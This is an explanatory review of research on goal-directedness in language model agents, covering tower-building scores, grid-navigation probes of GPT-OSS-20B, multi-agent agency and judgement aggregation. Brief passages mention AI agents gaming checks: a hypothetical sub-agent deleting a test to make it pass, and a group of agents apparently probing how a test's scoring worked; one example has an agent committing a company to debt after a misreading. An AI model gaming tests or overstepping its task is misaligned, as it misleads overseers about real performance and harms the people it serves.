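An agent may build a poor tower because it cannot measure well or because it does not bother to. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness does not separate the two. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it with this formula:

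GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

For example, suppose five blocks have heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. The table compares two imaginary models that build equally high towers.

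| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| What the model's abilities allow | 17.4 cm | 16.8 cm |
| What the model builds | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm |
| Score | 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75 | 1.8 / 1.8 = 1 |

Model B measures badly but does its best, while model A could have done better.

To fill in the second row for a real model, Everitt and colleagues first had it only measure the blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks, each time adding errors of the same size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

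In March and April 2025, they tested eight models, which the developers have since replaced with stronger ones. The other tasks were to divide three to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers, and to build them after measuring the blocks. During the building, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the requested one, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage had a 20% chance of appearing in the transcript.

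Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The extra measurements would have helped, because a single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings cuts that error roughly in half. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

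The score differs from ability, as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show. They were almost perfect at building towers specified for them, but when they also had to work out which towers to build, they did no better than the other models, so their scores were lower.

The length of the transcript does not explain most of these results. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models usually did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt slightly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

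A low score can still have more than one cause. A model may lack the ability to see how the steps fit together, but Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, which makes this explanation less likely. A model may also be pursuing another goal. If training has taught it to finish quickly, it may be balancing speed against height. The low score would then accurately reflect weak pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model pursues goals weakly in general.

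### GPT-OSS-20B on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model agent's behaviour and examined the model's internal states in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The agent used GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. On each pass, the prompt explained the rules, asked the agent to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and showed the whole grid as text. The model reasoned in writing and then named one of four directions.

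The 300 grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The agent attempted each grid ten times. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route needed. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The share was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in mazes.

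Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which left the grids equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the results. They conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

This test may miss a slight preference for one direction. An agent that slightly preferred moving right would do worse when mirroring moved the goal from right to left, and better when it moved the goal from left to right. If the random grids favoured neither side, these effects would roughly cancel out over 300 pairs. The high accuracy on most grids does rule out a strong preference.

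Arghal and colleagues also tested the agent in grids where a locked door blocked the way and it had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

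The 75% figure needs some care because fewer than 3% of the agent's moves in these grids were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. Still, together with the results for the two routes, it suggests that the key attracted the agent.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. Alternatively, the model may have followed advice in the prompt where it did not apply. The prompt included the rule that the agent must pick up the key before it could open the door, and its example grid contained both. An experimenter could test this explanation by removing the advice from the prompt, or by replacing the key with a symbol that is not associated with progress in games. If the agent still went out of its way for the key without this advice, the model's training would be the more likely cause.

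### Reading the map inside the model

When the agent makes a bad move, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has lost track of the goal or has a wrong idea of the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained *probes*, small networks meant to extract a particular fact from the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

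| What the probe tried to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | About 75% correct | About 60% correct | |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct | 25% |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than 7.3% | 0.1% |

The probe's map often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, although its best guess was on average less than two squares from the true position. After the model had reasoned, the probes recovered less information about the grid and more about the next move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's information, from a broad picture of the surroundings to what it needs for its next action.

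They also used the maps to re-examine the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe had read. These mistakes look like those of the delivery robot whose map wrongly marked shady paths as blocked. The agent seems to be heading for the goal with poor information, but a score based only on behaviour would count these mistakes as weaker pursuit of the goal.

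The 57.9% figure overstates how many mistakes the map explains, because some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by luck. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall than the probe's map did. On the 11-by-11 grids, for example, 84.1% of moves were right for the real grid and 77.3% for the map. If the map showed what the model believed, it should have predicted the moves better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this result to their method of reducing each blur to one position, and the fit did improve when they allowed three, five or ten possible positions. But with more positions to choose from, almost any move will suit one of them.

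The probe may also have supplied part of the map. On the 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right about only 39.1% of squares, compared with 75.7% for the more flexible one. The model could be storing the map in a complicated form, or the flexible probe could be working out some of it. Sutter and colleagues described this second problem for non-linear mappings.

Finally, the probes do not show that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues tested this by copying activity between runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once could change it, but this replaces nearly everything the model has computed at that point in the text, so it is weak evidence that the model uses the map. The study makes it plausible that the agent uses an internal map of the grid to choose its moves, but does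 not yet demonstrate this in the way that the swaps in the chess network demonstrated look-ahead.

### Can the whole have more agency than its parts?

Many developers now connect several language model agents, so that one can divide up a task and hand pieces to others. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that such a system can have more agency than any of its parts. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent and list three conditions:

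- the system generates actions directed at some objective, using information from its surroundings;
- it represents how actions are related to outcomes;
- it adapts when that relation changes, so that it still makes progress towards the objective.

A system can meet each condition to varying degrees. Miehling and colleagues think a thermostat fails the last two. A language model alone does somewhat better. In their view, it has learned which replies tend to go with which prompts, but lacks a good model of what its actions cause and adapts only to the text it is given.

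Suppose one agent can write computer code but not run it, and another can run code but not write it. Neither can find out alone whether a change repairs a fault, but together they can try a change, observe the result, and try something else if it fails. The pair adapts to the effects of its actions, which neither agent could do alone. Miehling and colleagues are clearly right in this sense, and the point is no more mysterious than a car being able to travel when its engine and wheels cannot do so separately.

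They also claim that if one agent breaks a task into pieces and gives a piece to a second agent, the second agent has a goal that no person wrote. On this view, each agent can choose only how to reach the goal it receives, but the pair has also set one of its own goals. The longer the chain of sub-goals grows, the less the original instruction constrains the later ones.

A single agent can also produce sub-goals that nobody wrote, as Remote Agent's planner did. The planner's sub-goals had to follow from a model that engineers had checked, whereas language model agents pass on instructions in their own words. An agent that asks another to "get the test to pass" may leave out the reason for the test, and the second agent might then delete the test.

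Miehling and colleagues also expect better reasoning about causes, and better awareness of mistakes, when agents explore their surroundings and compare how confident they are. They base this on research about infants, brains and groups of people, and report no experiments of their own. They add that agents will not gain these benefits unless designers provide for them. A system can also do worse than its parts, for example when two agents each wait for the other, as the processes in Remote Agent did.

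### Faults that pass from part to part

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that methods for explaining a model cannot by themselves explain why a whole system failed. One reason is that an early error can affect later steps. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice for £1,500 as £15,000. Over the next several steps, it reasons that the payment needs a loan, opens a loan application, and commits the company to a debt. An explanation of the last step would correctly show that the model was responding to the words "loan approved", but it would not reveal the misread invoice.

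The explanations of different parts also come in different forms, so an engineer has no common scale on which to compare them. She might have a picture with the important pixels highlighted for the misreading, a list of important words for the reasoning, and a log of commands for the loan application.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate a related problem with SHAP, a common method for explaining a model's output. SHAP divides the credit for a result among several inputs by working out how much each adds to every combination of the others. It can compare the effects of income and age on a credit rating, since either can matter without the other. But an agent may need its model, memory and tools together. Only one of the eight possible combinations of these parts then works, so SHAP would give each part a third of the credit, whichever one caused the fault in a particular run.

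These are good reasons to study the connections between parts. Zhu and colleagues also claim that some failures of the whole system cannot be fully explained by explaining its components. They offer no experiments to support this, and the invoice case does not require such a strong conclusion. A record of what each step passed to the next would let the engineer trace the £15,000 back to the misreading, much as the Remote Agent team used messages between components to narrow their search. Every fact in that explanation would be about a part or a connection. Zhu and colleagues mostly recommend this kind of record, along with tools for tracing causes through it.

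### Three modules vote

When many agents act together, people may want to describe what the group is trying to do. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that a large group of agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test's scoring worked. How a group combines its members' judgements partly determines whether such a description can be true of the group when it isn't true of most of its members.

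The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a puzzle that also applies to software. Suppose a system has three modules and should take an action only if it is both permitted and useful.

| | Permitted? | Useful? | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module B | Yes | No | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most modules accept that the action is permitted and most accept that it is useful, but two of the three reject acting. The majority's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each module's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can treat all voters equally, treat all questions in the same way, and give a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of votes.

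The scaffold's designer therefore has to choose what the modules vote on, because two systems with identical modules giving identical answers can behave in opposite ways. The system will act if the modules vote on the two premises and the scaffold draws the conclusion, but not if they vote directly on whether to act.

The puzzle shows that a system's judgement can differ from that of most of its modules on the same question. Someone who polled the modules on whether to act would wrongly predict the behaviour of the system that votes on the premises. The puzzle does not show that the judgement is something beyond the parts, since anyone who knows the votes and the scaffold's rule can calculate it. The rule is part of the architecture, so the component-level description already includes it.

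The puzzle also doesn't show that the system has a goal. Three cards with fixed answers and a person to count them would produce the same result. Showing that the system has a goal would require the kind of evidence that Kenton and colleagues look for, such as how the system responds when its actions begin to have different effects. Suppose the actions it approved started to cause harm, and it consulted different modules or changed its voting rule until the harm stopped. That would be some reason to say that the system as a whole was trying to avoid harm, even if no module was instructed to.
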